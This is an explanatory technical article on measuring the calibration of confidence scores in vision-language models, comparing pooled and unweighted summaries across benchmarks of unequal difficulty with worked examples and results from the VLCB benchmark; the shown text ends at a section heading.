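# Calibration of Confidence in Vision-Language Models: Pooled and Unweighted Summaries Across Benchmarks of Unequal Difficulty

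## Confidence scores, calibration and the two ways to summarise them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and replies in text. A user can show it a photograph and ask whether it contains a spoon, or show it a medical scan and ask which organ a marked area belongs to. Its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so researchers attach a confidence score to each answer, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

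Researchers usually test a method of producing confidence scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. To summarise the results as one figure per method, they can either pool the questions from all the benchmarks and compute the figure once, or compute it on each benchmark and take an unweighted average. The two summaries can disagree about how far one method is ahead of another, and sometimes about which one is ahead. Both figures exist for VLCB, the Vision-Language Model Confidence Estimation Benchmark. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, built it from seven datasets and used it to compare eight confidence methods on five VLMs.

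### Where the scores come from

In a typical VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model takes those vectors and the question as input and generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the language model computes a probability for every possible next token. It does not compute the probability that the finished answer is correct, so that probability has to be estimated another way.

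The simplest source of a confidence score is a number that the model states in its reply, called verbalised confidence. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) defines it as an output that the model gives along with its answer, in response to the same prompt. These numbers are easy to obtain, even when a company offers its model only as an online service. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that language models mostly state values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, while their accuracy is well below that. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, found the same overconfidence in most of the VLMs they tested, though OpenAI's o3 was a clear exception. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites one explanation, that models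 imitate the way people write about certainty in the training text.

Token probabilities are another source. If the answer has $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, a common score is their geometric mean,

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right),$$

which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. The weakness is that these probabilities concern wording. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows": every word follows naturally from the ones before it, and the sentence is false.

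One can also put the same question to the model $M$ times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the replies $\hat a_m$ match the original answer $a$:

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\hat a_m = a\}.$$

If four of five repeats match, the confidence is 0.8. Each repeat requires another run of the model, and a mistake that the model makes every time gets a confidence of 1.0.

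Finally, there are probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer. Training a probe requires a set of questions with the model's answers already marked right or wrong. It also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out models that a company serves only over the internet.

VLCB includes seven existing methods. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced two of them, P(True) and P(I Know), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and Self-Probing comes from Xiong and colleagues. In the versions that Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran, they work as follows:

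- P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and converts the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability.
- Self-Probing shows the model the question and its answer in a second query and asks for a percentage.
- Prompt Ensembles puts the question to the model in eleven wordings and averages the geometric-mean token probability of the eleven replies.
- P(I Know) is a probe that reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
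- SAPLMA is a probe that reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of the model's answer.
- InternalInspector is a larger probe that reads three kinds of internal state from every layer and processes them the way an image classifier processes the colour channels of a picture.
- CCPS nudges the final hidden states in small steps and trains a classifier on how much the model's token predictions shift.

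Prompt Ensembles comes closest to measuring agreement, but it never compares the eleven replies with one another. The eighth method, BICR (Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking), is Khanmohammadi and colleagues' own. It is a probe in the same position as P(I Know), with an extra training term. For questions the model answers correctly, this term pushes confidence with the real image above confidence with a blacked-out one.

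### Measuring calibration

Let answer $i$ have confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where $y_i = 1$ if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Nobody can check this condition directly on a finite test, because few answers share exactly the same score. The usual way round the difficulty is to sort the answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_K$ by confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

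$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $\mathrm{acc}(B_k)$ is the share of correct answers in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_k)$ is their mean confidence. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

Take these ten answers, six of them correct:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
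| Confidence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct? | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Use two bins, one up to 0.5 and one above it. The lower bin holds four answers with mean confidence 0.3, and two of the four are correct, so its accuracy is 0.5 and its gap 0.2. The upper bin holds six answers with mean confidence 0.8, of which four are correct, so its accuracy is 0.667 and its gap 0.133. Then

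$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac{4}{10}(0.2) + \tfrac{6}{10}(0.133) = 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16.$$

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. With ten bins of width 0.1, the same ten answers have an ECE of 0.24. With a single bin the ECE is zero, because their mean confidence and their accuracy are both 0.6. Overconfident answers offset underconfident ones in a wide bin, which is called cancellation. Splitting a bin can therefore raise ECE but never lower it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, tried both designs on question answering and found little difference.

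The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score for the ten answers is 0.226. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 always produces a score of 0.25, so these confidences are only slightly better than that. A low Brier score requires both well-calibrated confidences and some ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

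### Measuring discrimination

That second ability is discrimination; some papers call it failure prediction. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ incorrect answers,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{c_i = c_j\}\Bigr].$$

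The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 16 of them and ties in three, so AUROC is 17.5/24, or 0.73, compared with 0.5 for chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would make calibration much worse but leave AUROC unchanged.

AUCPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends on order alone. Go down the list of distinct confidence values from the highest. At the $k$-th value, precision $P_k$ is the share of correct answers among those with at least that much confidence, and recall $R_k$ is the share of all correct answers that are among them. Then, with $R_0 = 0$,

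$$\mathrm{AUCPR} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

For the ten answers this gives 0.80. A random ordering scores about the share of answers that are correct, here 0.6, so the chance level of AUCPR depends on accuracy and a high value may mean little. In VLCB, the model Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answers 88.7% of the questions in POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. P(True) has a high AUCPR there, 93.0%, but its AUROC is 55.4%, which is close to guessing.

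Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. Suppose again that six of ten answers are correct. One method gives all ten a confidence of 0.6. Another gives each correct answer 0.95 and each incorrect answer 0.85. With ten equal-width bins, the results are:

| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC | AUCPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 if correct, 0.85 if not | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

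The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. The other scores separate right answers from wrong ones without error, though 0.85 would be badly misleading if read as a probability.

This happens with real methods too. With InternVL3.5-14B on GMAI-MMBench, VLCB's medical dataset, P(True) has the best AUROC of the eight methods (68.7%) but the worst ECE (36.8%). Kadavath and colleagues saw a milder version of this when adding worked examples to the P(True) prompt improved calibration more than AUROC.

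### Three ways to combine datasets

Suppose there are $D$ datasets. Dataset $d$ has $n_d$ questions, and $S_d$ is the list of its confidence–outcome pairs for one model and one method. Let $N = n_1 + \dots + n_D$, and let $m$ be any of the metrics above. The pooled summary merges the lists and computes the metric once:

$$m_{\text{pooled}} = m(S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_D).$$

The sample-weighted mean computes the metric on each dataset and averages the results in proportion to size:

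$$m_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{n_d}{N}\,m(S_d).$$

The unweighted dataset average gives every dataset the same say:

$$m_{\text{unweighted}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} m(S_d).$$

The pooled summary and the unweighted average differ in whether the datasets are merged before the calculation and in how much each dataset counts. The sample-weighted mean differs from the pooled summary only in the merging, so it is a useful intermediate between the two. For the Brier score it equals the pooled summary exactly, because that score is a plain mean over answers. For ECE and AUROC it generally does not, and with ECE the merging can hide errors. Kadavath and colleagues changed only the weighting when they merged five datasets into one chart of P(True) results but gave each dataset the same total weight.

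Pooled and unweighted summaries can rank the same two methods differently, as two imaginary datasets show. Dataset A has 9,000 questions, and the model answers 90% of them correctly. Dataset B has 1,000, and the model answers 40% correctly. Real benchmarks can differ this much. Method X gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, so its ECE is 0 on A and 0.5 on B. Method Y gives 0.8 to every answer in A and 0.5 to every answer in B, so its ECE is 0.1 on each. Y has the better unweighted average, 0.10 against 0.25. When the 10,000 answers are pooled, all of X's fall into one bin, where accuracy is 8,500/10,000 = 0.85, so its ECE is 0.05. Y's is still 0.10, so X does better. The sample-weighted means are also 0.05 and 0.10, so the reversal comes entirely from the weights. X is better for someone who gets nine questions like A's for every one like B's, and worse for someone who cares equally about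 both kinds.

Two of the seven datasets in VLCB supply about 71% of the 30,514 test questions, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues say they report both summaries because of this skew. Their pooled figure for a model uses every test question for which all eight methods returned a score, between 30,241 and 30,501 depending on the model. Their unweighted figure leaves out any dataset with fewer than 100 such questions. This excludes LLaVA-in-the-Wild, which has 60, so the average covers six datasets, although their description of the benchmark gives all seven equal weight. The headline numbers for both summaries are plain averages over the five VLMs, so even the pooled one gives each model equal weight.

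A metric called MacroCE is easy to mistake for one of these summaries. In machine learning "macro" usually signals an average that gives groups equal weight, and a reader who has just been thinking about datasets will take the groups to be datasets. In the macro-average calibration error of Si and colleagues they are the correct and the incorrect answers:

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \frac12\left[\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}(1-c_i) + \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0}c_i\right].$$

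For the ten answers in the worked example, MacroCE is ½(0.333 + 0.5) = 0.42. It can be computed on a single dataset, on pooled data, or on each dataset before averaging, so readers can't tell from the name how a paper combined its benchmarks. It also doesn't measure calibration in the sense that ECE does. Any constant score has a MacroCE of exactly 0.5, even one that matches the accuracy perfectly, because the formula depends only on the difference between the mean confidence of correct answers and that of incorrect ones. Si and colleagues intended this. When they rescaled a question-answering system's confidences with a single tuned constant on HotpotQA, a text-only dataset, ECE fell from 41.0% to 12.5%, while MacroCE fell only from 45.7% to 45.5%.

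## How accuracy on a benchmark drives its calibration error

A method that gives nearly every answer the same high confidence looks well calibrated on a dataset where the model is nearly always right, and badly calibrated on one where it is often wrong. Some methods in VLCB behave much like this, so their ECE on a dataset depends mostly on the model's accuracy on it.

### Seven datasets and five models

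Khanmohammadi and colleagues assembled VLCB's test set from existing benchmarks. The largest is GQA, which has short questions about everyday photographs, such as whether a horse is to the left or right of a person. Together, GQA and POPE supply most of the questions. GMAI-MMBench has multiple-choice questions about medical images, and MME-Finance has questions about financial charts. MMMU-Pro, which contains college-level problems in 30 subjects, appears twice, once with four answer options per question and once with ten. LLaVA-in-the-Wild has open-ended questions.

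The five VLMs, all open-weight, were instructed to answer briefly and limited to 64 tokens per answer. GPT-5 mini then marked every answer against the reference answer. To check the marking, one of the authors re-marked 350 answers without seeing GPT-5 mini's verdicts, and reached a clear verdict on 348. The two markers agreed on 342 of those. GPT-5 mini was stricter in three of the six disagreements and more lenient in the other three. Marking errors this rare cannot explain accuracy gaps of tens of points.

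The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Dataset | Questions | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | InternVL3.5-14B | Gemma-3-27B | DeepSeek-VL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 9,000 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| GQA | 12,568 | 69.0 | 70.4 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 53.8 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 4,549 | 52.3 | 35.3 | 60.0 | 48.9 | 36.7 |
| MME-Finance | 892 | 51.7 | 21.7 | 51.6 | 42.7 | 29.7 |
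| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 60 | 46.7 | 30.0 | 25.0 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 1,720 | 47.1 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 18.4 |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 1,725 | 37.2 | 18.4 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| All questions | 30,514 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 62.7 | 55.0 |

A model's difficulty heterogeneity is the spread of its accuracy across datasets, and it is wide for all five models. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy ranges from 37.2% on ten-option MMMU-Pro to 88.7% on POPE, and DeepSeek-VL2's from 10.7% to 84.1%. Difficulty also depends on the model. The medical questions are much harder for LLaVA-NeXT-13B than for InternVL3.5-14B, although the two do about equally well on GQA. LLaVA-in-the-Wild is InternVL's worst dataset and Gemma's third best, but it has only 60 questions, so any of its figures could easily be off by ten points.

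### When confidence stays the same

Suppose a method gives every answer in a dataset the same confidence $c$, and the model's accuracy on that dataset is $a$. All the answers then fall into one bin, whose mean confidence is $c$ and whose accuracy is $a$. The sum in the definition of ECE has a single term with weight 1, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = |c - a|.$$

Real scores vary, but the result survives in a weaker form. Let $\bar c$ be the mean confidence over the whole dataset. The signed gaps of the bins, weighted by size, add up to the overall gap:

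$$\sum_{k}\frac{|B_k|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_k)-\mathrm{acc}(B_k)\bigr) = \bar c - a.$$

ECE adds up the same gaps without their signs, so it can't be smaller than the size of this total:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge |\bar c - a|.$$

ECE equals the absolute difference between mean confidence $\bar c$ and accuracy $a$ when every bin errs in the same direction. A method that is overconfident in every bin therefore has an ECE of $\bar c - a$, however much its scores vary between answers. If such a method's mean confidence stays the same on harder questions, each percentage point of accuracy lost adds a percentage point of ECE.

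Prompt Ensembles, which averages token probabilities, comes very close to this with Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding its ECE to the accuracy recovers its mean confidence, provided that it is overconfident in every bin:

| Dataset | Correct (%) | ECE (%) | Implied mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 88.7 | 1.4 | 90.1 |
| GQA | 69.0 | 18.1 | 87.1 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 53.0 | 31.4 | 84.4 |
| MME-Finance | 51.6 | 40.4 | 92.0 |
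| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 46.4 | 38.6 | 85.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 30.7 | 58.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 23.9 | 65.0 | 88.9 |

Accuracy falls by 65 points from the top of the table to the bottom, while the implied confidence stays between 84% and 92%.

The accuracies here come from the Prompt Ensembles results. For MMMU-Pro, they are lower than the 47.1% and 37.2% in the accuracy table above, and only the lower figures fit the formula. An accuracy of 37.2% with an ECE of 65.0% would imply a mean confidence of 102%. On the other five datasets, the two sources agree to within one percentage point.

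Not every method follows the pattern. P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is correct, has an ECE of 49.6% on POPE, the easiest dataset. Its results there imply that more than half of the correct answers got a confidence below 0.5. The right answer to half of POPE's questions is "no", so the model may be answering the original question again instead of judging its reply. BICR is a more useful exception. Its ECE with Qwen3-VL-8B stays between 6.3% and 18.0% on all seven datasets because its confidence falls on the harder ones.

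### One model stuck near certainty, one too cautious

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, found an even clearer case of constant confidence while comparing two models small enough to run on modest hardware, SmolVLM2-500M and a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with its weights compressed to four bits each. Each model answered 2,000 questions about photographs from VQAv2 and described 2,000 images from COCO Captions. The confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

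| Model | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VQAv2 | 55.6 | 44.3 | overconfident |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | COCO Captions | 91.1 | 8.7 | overconfident |
| SmolVLM2-500M | VQAv2 | 47.8 | 22.8 | overconfident |
| SmolVLM2-500M | COCO Captions | 92.2 | 43.1 | underconfident |

On VQAv2, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mean confidence of 0.999, and all 2,000 scores fell in the top bin. So the ECE that Erol measured, 0.443, is just the mean confidence minus the accuracy of 0.556. On COCO Captions all the model's scores were again in the top bin and were no more informative, but the ECE was one fifth as large because the captions counted as correct more often than the VQAv2 answers did.

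SmolVLM2-500M, by contrast, was underconfident on COCO Captions. Most of its scores lay between 0.37 and 0.63, far below its accuracy, so an easier dataset would make its ECE worse. Erol attributes part of the underconfidence to the length of the captions, because longer captions have more chances to include unlikely tokens that lower the score.

How the captions were marked probably matters at least as much. A caption counted as correct if it shared even one content word of three or more letters with the reference caption, and Erol warns that this inflates both models' accuracy. If the confidence scores stayed the same but a stricter marker accepted only half of each model's captions, Qwen's ECE would rise to about 50%, while SmolVLM2's could fall almost to zero.

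SmolVLM2 is better calibrated on VQAv2 and Qwen is better calibrated on COCO Captions, but neither result is strong evidence of how well calibrated the model would be on a third dataset. The models also differ in size, numerical precision and architecture, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

A low ECE on an easy dataset shows that average confidence is close to accuracy on questions of that kind, which is useful to someone who will only face such questions. But confidence might not drop on harder questions, and wrong answers might not get lower scores than right ones. On POPE, a rule that assigns 0.9 to every answer from Qwen3-VL-8B would have an ECE of 1.3%, lower than all eight methods in VLCB. The best of these, Prompt Ensembles, has an ECE of 1.4%. BICR has a higher ECE, 7.5%, but separates right answers from wrong ones much better than Prompt Ensembles does, with an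 AUROC of 81.6% against 67.2%. On ten-option MMMU-Pro, BICR has by far the lowest ECE of the three at 12.5%, while the constant 0.9 would have 52.8% and Prompt Ensembles has 65.0%.

### The same questions made harder

POPE and MMMU-Pro differ in almost everything, including their images, subject matter and answer format. A fairer test would hold the questions fixed and change only their difficulty. The two versions of MMMU-Pro come close to this, because they draw on the same pool of questions and differ in the number of wrong options. Going from four options to ten lowers the five models' accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 points.

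With Prompt Ensembles, ECE rises by almost exactly as much as accuracy falls. The accuracies in this table again come from that method's own results:

| Model | Correct, four → ten options (%) | Change | ECE, four → ten options (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.7 → 23.9 | −6.8 | 58.3 → 65.0 | +6.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 26.4 → 22.5 | −3.9 | 63.6 → 67.6 | +4.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 18.9 → 15.8 | −3.1 | 53.6 → 56.6 | +3.0 |

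Adding six wrong options made these models less accurate but left their average token probabilities unchanged. This is among the clearest demonstrations in VLCB of how accuracy drives calibration error.

With Qwen3-VL-8B, the ECE of P(I Know) rose 16 points, from 25.5% to 41.5%, while accuracy fell by about 10. With LLaVA-NeXT-13B, it rose 23 points while accuracy fell 9. ECE rose by more than accuracy fell, so confidence apparently increased as the questions got harder. Longer questions may be part of the reason. Besides the change in option count, the average question grows from 54 words to 78 between the versions. P(I Know) is computed from the model's state at the end of the prompt, so the added text may have affected the score directly. The success rate of blind guessing also drops, from 25% to 10%.

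A second design changes the language. Khanmohammadi, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, ran the same five VLMs on financial questions with every VLCB method except P(I Know). MME-Finance exists in English and in Chinese, and they treat the pair as a controlled contrast, with the same tasks at two levels of difficulty. Accuracy over all five models is 44.8% in English and 34.5% in Chinese, a fall of 10.3 points. They computed ECE once over the answers of all five models:

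| Method | ECE, English (%) | ECE, Chinese (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 17.5 | 29.7 | +12.2 |
| Self-Probing | 49.1 | 58.1 | +9.0 |
| Prompt Ensembles | 37.3 | 46.0 | +8.7 |
| CCPS | 30.6 | 37.5 | +6.9 |
| InternalInspector | 12.4 | 18.0 | +5.6 |
| P(True) | 32.5 | 35.3 | +2.8 |
| BICR | 13.8 | 13.7 | −0.1 |

For Self-Probing and Prompt Ensembles, ECE again rises by most of the drop in accuracy. Self-Probing shows the same pattern on the study's two other datasets, FinMME and FinChart-Bench, where the models are 41.8% and 60.8% accurate. Its accuracy and ECE add up to between 92% and 96% on all four sets of questions, so the models state nearly the same confidence on each set. BICR's ECE doesn't rise in Chinese. It is lowest on FinMME, at 8.6%, and highest on FinChart-Bench, the easiest of the four sets, at 14.9%.

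The comparison between languages is less controlled than it looks. Nearly all of the fall in accuracy from English to Chinese comes from three models: LLaVA-NeXT-13B drops from 28.3% to 6.9%, Gemma-3-27B from 48.9% to 28.9%, and DeepSeek-VL2 from 35.4% to 28.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B loses one point and InternVL3.5-14B gains one. The Chinese questions are evidently not harder in themselves, since these two models score about the same on both sets. They test both whether a model can read Chinese and whether it can read a chart. The sets also differ in size, with 1,171 English questions and 1,103 Chinese ones, so some questions have no counterpart. The description of the English set is inconsistent, because one passage mentions the 892-question subset from VLCB. The accuracies differ from VLCB's by several points, which suggests that the results use the larger set.

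### What low accuracy measures

The trained probes' calibration error on low-accuracy benchmarks may reflect unfamiliar questions rather than hard ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probes only on GQA, with 20,000 questions for training and 5,000 for tuning, to test how well they transfer. The medical, financial and college-level questions are therefore both harder than GQA and unlike the probes' training data. POPE is also absent from the training data, but it resembles GQA in having short questions about everyday photographs.

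Self-Probing and Prompt Ensembles involve no training, so a mismatch with a probe's training data can't explain why their ECE rises on the hard datasets. For the probes, though, accuracy alone doesn't explain ECE. Qwen3-VL-8B is almost equally accurate on GMAI-MMBench (52.3%) and MME-Finance (51.7%), yet SAPLMA's ECE is 34.2% on the first and 10.0% on the second. Something about the medical questions in GMAI-MMBench, beyond their difficulty, worsens that probe's calibration. Measuring how much of the error comes from a training mismatch would require probes trained on hard questions too.

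Low accuracy may also have little to do with a model's knowledge. DeepSeek-VL2 gets 18.4% on four-option MMMU-Pro, where random guessing would get about 25%. With 1,720 questions, chance alone would produce a deviation of about one point, so a shortfall of more than six points is too large to be chance. It probably arises because many replies never name an option. DeepSeek-VL2's replies to these questions average 30.5 words, compared with 5.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and some are empty. A model that starts by writing out its reasoning can easily hit the 64-token limit before it gives an answer, which leaves the marker nothing to accept.

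The cause of low accuracy makes no difference to the ECE calculation, since an answer that breaks off lowers $a$ just as a wrong one does, but it matters a great deal for interpretation. A longer token limit might raise DeepSeek-VL2's accuracy and so lower the ECE of every overconfident method without improving the methods. It might also raise the ECE of a method that currently benefits from low accuracy. BICR has the lowest ECE of the eight methods on this dataset, 15.6%, but its AUROC is 45.7%, which is worse than guessing. Its ECE is low because it gives most answers low scores, not because it separates right answers from wrong ones.

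Guessing also complicates comparisons between datasets. Random guessing would get half of POPE right but only a tenth of ten-option MMMU-Pro, so some of the gap between 88.7% and 37.2% accuracy comes from the question format.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with language models on a graduate economics exam, suggests that models' own ratings of question difficulty are not a good substitute for dataset accuracy. The ratings identified the very hardest tasks, but below that level they barely tracked the models' own success. Dataset accuracy is a crude measure of difficulty, but it is the quantity that appears in the formula.

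### The hard–easy effect

Psychologists described the same pattern in people decades earlier. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that overconfidence grows as questions get harder and gives way to underconfidence on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) review work on this hard–easy effect before testing for it in AI models, and they consider the simplest explanation to be statistical. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will respond too weakly when accuracy changes, even without emotional or motivational bias.

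Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. A judge guesses whether each question is easy or hard and is right three times in four. When a question seems easy, the chance of a right answer is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80. When it seems hard, the chance is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge states these numbers as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated over all the questions.

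A judge who makes the best possible use of a noisy signal still shows a hard–easy effect when the questions are sorted by their true difficulty. On the easy questions, the judge's mean confidence is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75, which is 15 points too low. On the hard ones it is 0.65, which is 15 points too high.

The way researchers measure the effect creates a second artefact. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so if a model scores low on a dataset by chance, the dataset will look harder and the model more overconfident. This hardly matters with thousands of questions, but it could matter with the 60 in LLaVA-in-the-Wild.

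This probably excuses little of the VLCB pattern. The judge in the example can't see which questions are hard, whereas the datasets in VLCB are easy to tell apart. POPE's questions all ask whether an object is in the image, and MMMU-Pro's come with a list of options. A method could learn to recognise these formats and how often the model succeeds at each, then adjust its confidence accordingly.

Michael and colleagues removed both artefacts with LifeEval, a text-only test. It gives a language model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability, so luck doesn't affect the scoring, and the difficulty of each question is clear from the prompt. The effect still appeared. On average, eleven models from 2024 and 2025 were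 overconfident on the one-year questions, with mean confidence of 34.2% against an actual probability of 9.6%, and underconfident on the twenty-year questions, with 80.5% against 92.0%.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) provides similar evidence, with less control over difficulty. It derives estimates of success from twelve language models' ratings of effort. For all twelve, estimated success minus accuracy was higher on the hard set of tasks than on the standard set. GPT's estimates went from 1.5 points too high on the standard set to 25.7 points too high on the hard set, and Claude's went from 16.9 points too low to 6.0 points too low.

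The size of the effect in LifeEval varies widely between models. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises for each point of added difficulty. A value of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty, like the constant $c$ in the formula. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The six models without built-in reasoning averaged 0.73, and the five reasoning models averaged 0.17, with DeepSeek-R1 as low as 0.05.

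## What pooling does to calibration error

If a method is overconfident on hard datasets and underconfident on easy ones, the errors offset each other when the datasets are pooled. Pooled ECE can then be lower than the ECE on every dataset in the pool. It never exceeds the sample-weighted mean of the datasets' ECEs if every calculation uses the same fixed bins.

### The inequality

Take the answers from dataset $d$ whose confidence falls in bin $k$, and add up confidence minus outcome:

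$$G_{dk} = \sum_{i \,\in\, d,\; i \,\in\, B_k} (c_i - y_i).$$

A positive total means overconfidence in that bin, and a negative one means underconfidence. The total equals the number of answers in the bin times the gap between their mean confidence and their accuracy, so the ECE of dataset $d$ is

$$\mathrm{ECE}_d = \frac{1}{n_d}\sum_k |G_{dk}|.$$

Merging the datasets adds their totals within each bin before taking the absolute value:

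$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \Bigl|\sum_d G_{dk}\Bigr|.$$

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Applying this in every bin and then regrouping the terms by dataset gives

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_d |G_{dk}| \;=\; \sum_d \frac{n_d}{N}\,\mathrm{ECE}_d .$$

Pooled calibration error equals the size-weighted average of the per-dataset errors when no bin combines overconfidence on one dataset with underconfidence on another. The direction of the error may still differ between bins. For example, if a method's low scores are too low and its high scores are too high on every dataset, pooling cancels none of its error.

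The size of the gap also has a simple form. In bin $k$, let $O_k$ be the sum of the positive totals and $U_k$ the size of the sum of the negative ones. Separately the datasets contribute $O_k + U_k$, and merged they contribute $|O_k - U_k|$, which is smaller by twice the lesser of the two. Cancellation therefore removes

$$\frac{2}{N}\sum_k \min(O_k, U_k)$$

from the sample-weighted mean. If pooling lowers ECE by two points, one point of overconfidence has offset one point of underconfidence.

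Pooled ECE can exceed the unweighted average of the per-dataset ECEs. If a model has an ECE of 0.2 on a dataset of 9,000 questions and is perfectly calibrated on another of 1,000, its pooled ECE can be as high as 0.18, while the unweighted average is 0.1.

The proof also fails for bins with equal numbers of answers, which Kadavath and colleagues used, because merging the datasets moves the bin edges. Suppose dataset A has 50 answers at confidence 0.2, with 20 correct; 50 at 0.6, with 20 correct; and 100 at 0.8, with 80 correct. Dataset B has 50 answers at 0.4, with 20 correct, and 50 at 0.5, with 25 correct. With two equal-count bins, both datasets have an ECE of zero. In A's lower bin, the errors at 0.2 and 0.6 offset each other. Pooling puts these two groups in different bins, so their errors no longer offset and ECE rises to 0.067.

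### Two methods that change places

Consider two datasets of equal size, one on which the model is right 90% of the time and one on which it is right 50% of the time. One method gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. A rival gives 0.95 on the first dataset and 0.55 on the second. With ten equal-width bins:

| Confidence | ECE, easy dataset | ECE, hard dataset | Pooled ECE | Pooled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
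| 0.7 on both | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.210 |
| 0.95 on easy, 0.55 on hard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.173 |

Pooled ECE is lower for the constant confidence of 0.7 than for the other method, although the other method has a quarter of the ECE on each dataset. Methods X and Y in the first section also swapped ranks, but that happened because the datasets differed in size. Here the datasets are the same size, so the reversal comes entirely from merging them.

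The Brier score prefers the rival however the datasets are combined. For a constant confidence $c$ on a dataset with accuracy $a$, it equals

$$a(1-a) + (c-a)^2 .$$

The error $c-a$ is squared before averaging, so an error of $+0.2$ on one dataset cannot offset an error of $-0.2$ on another. Merging alone never changes the Brier score, but changing the weights can.

### Cancellation and weighting in VLCB

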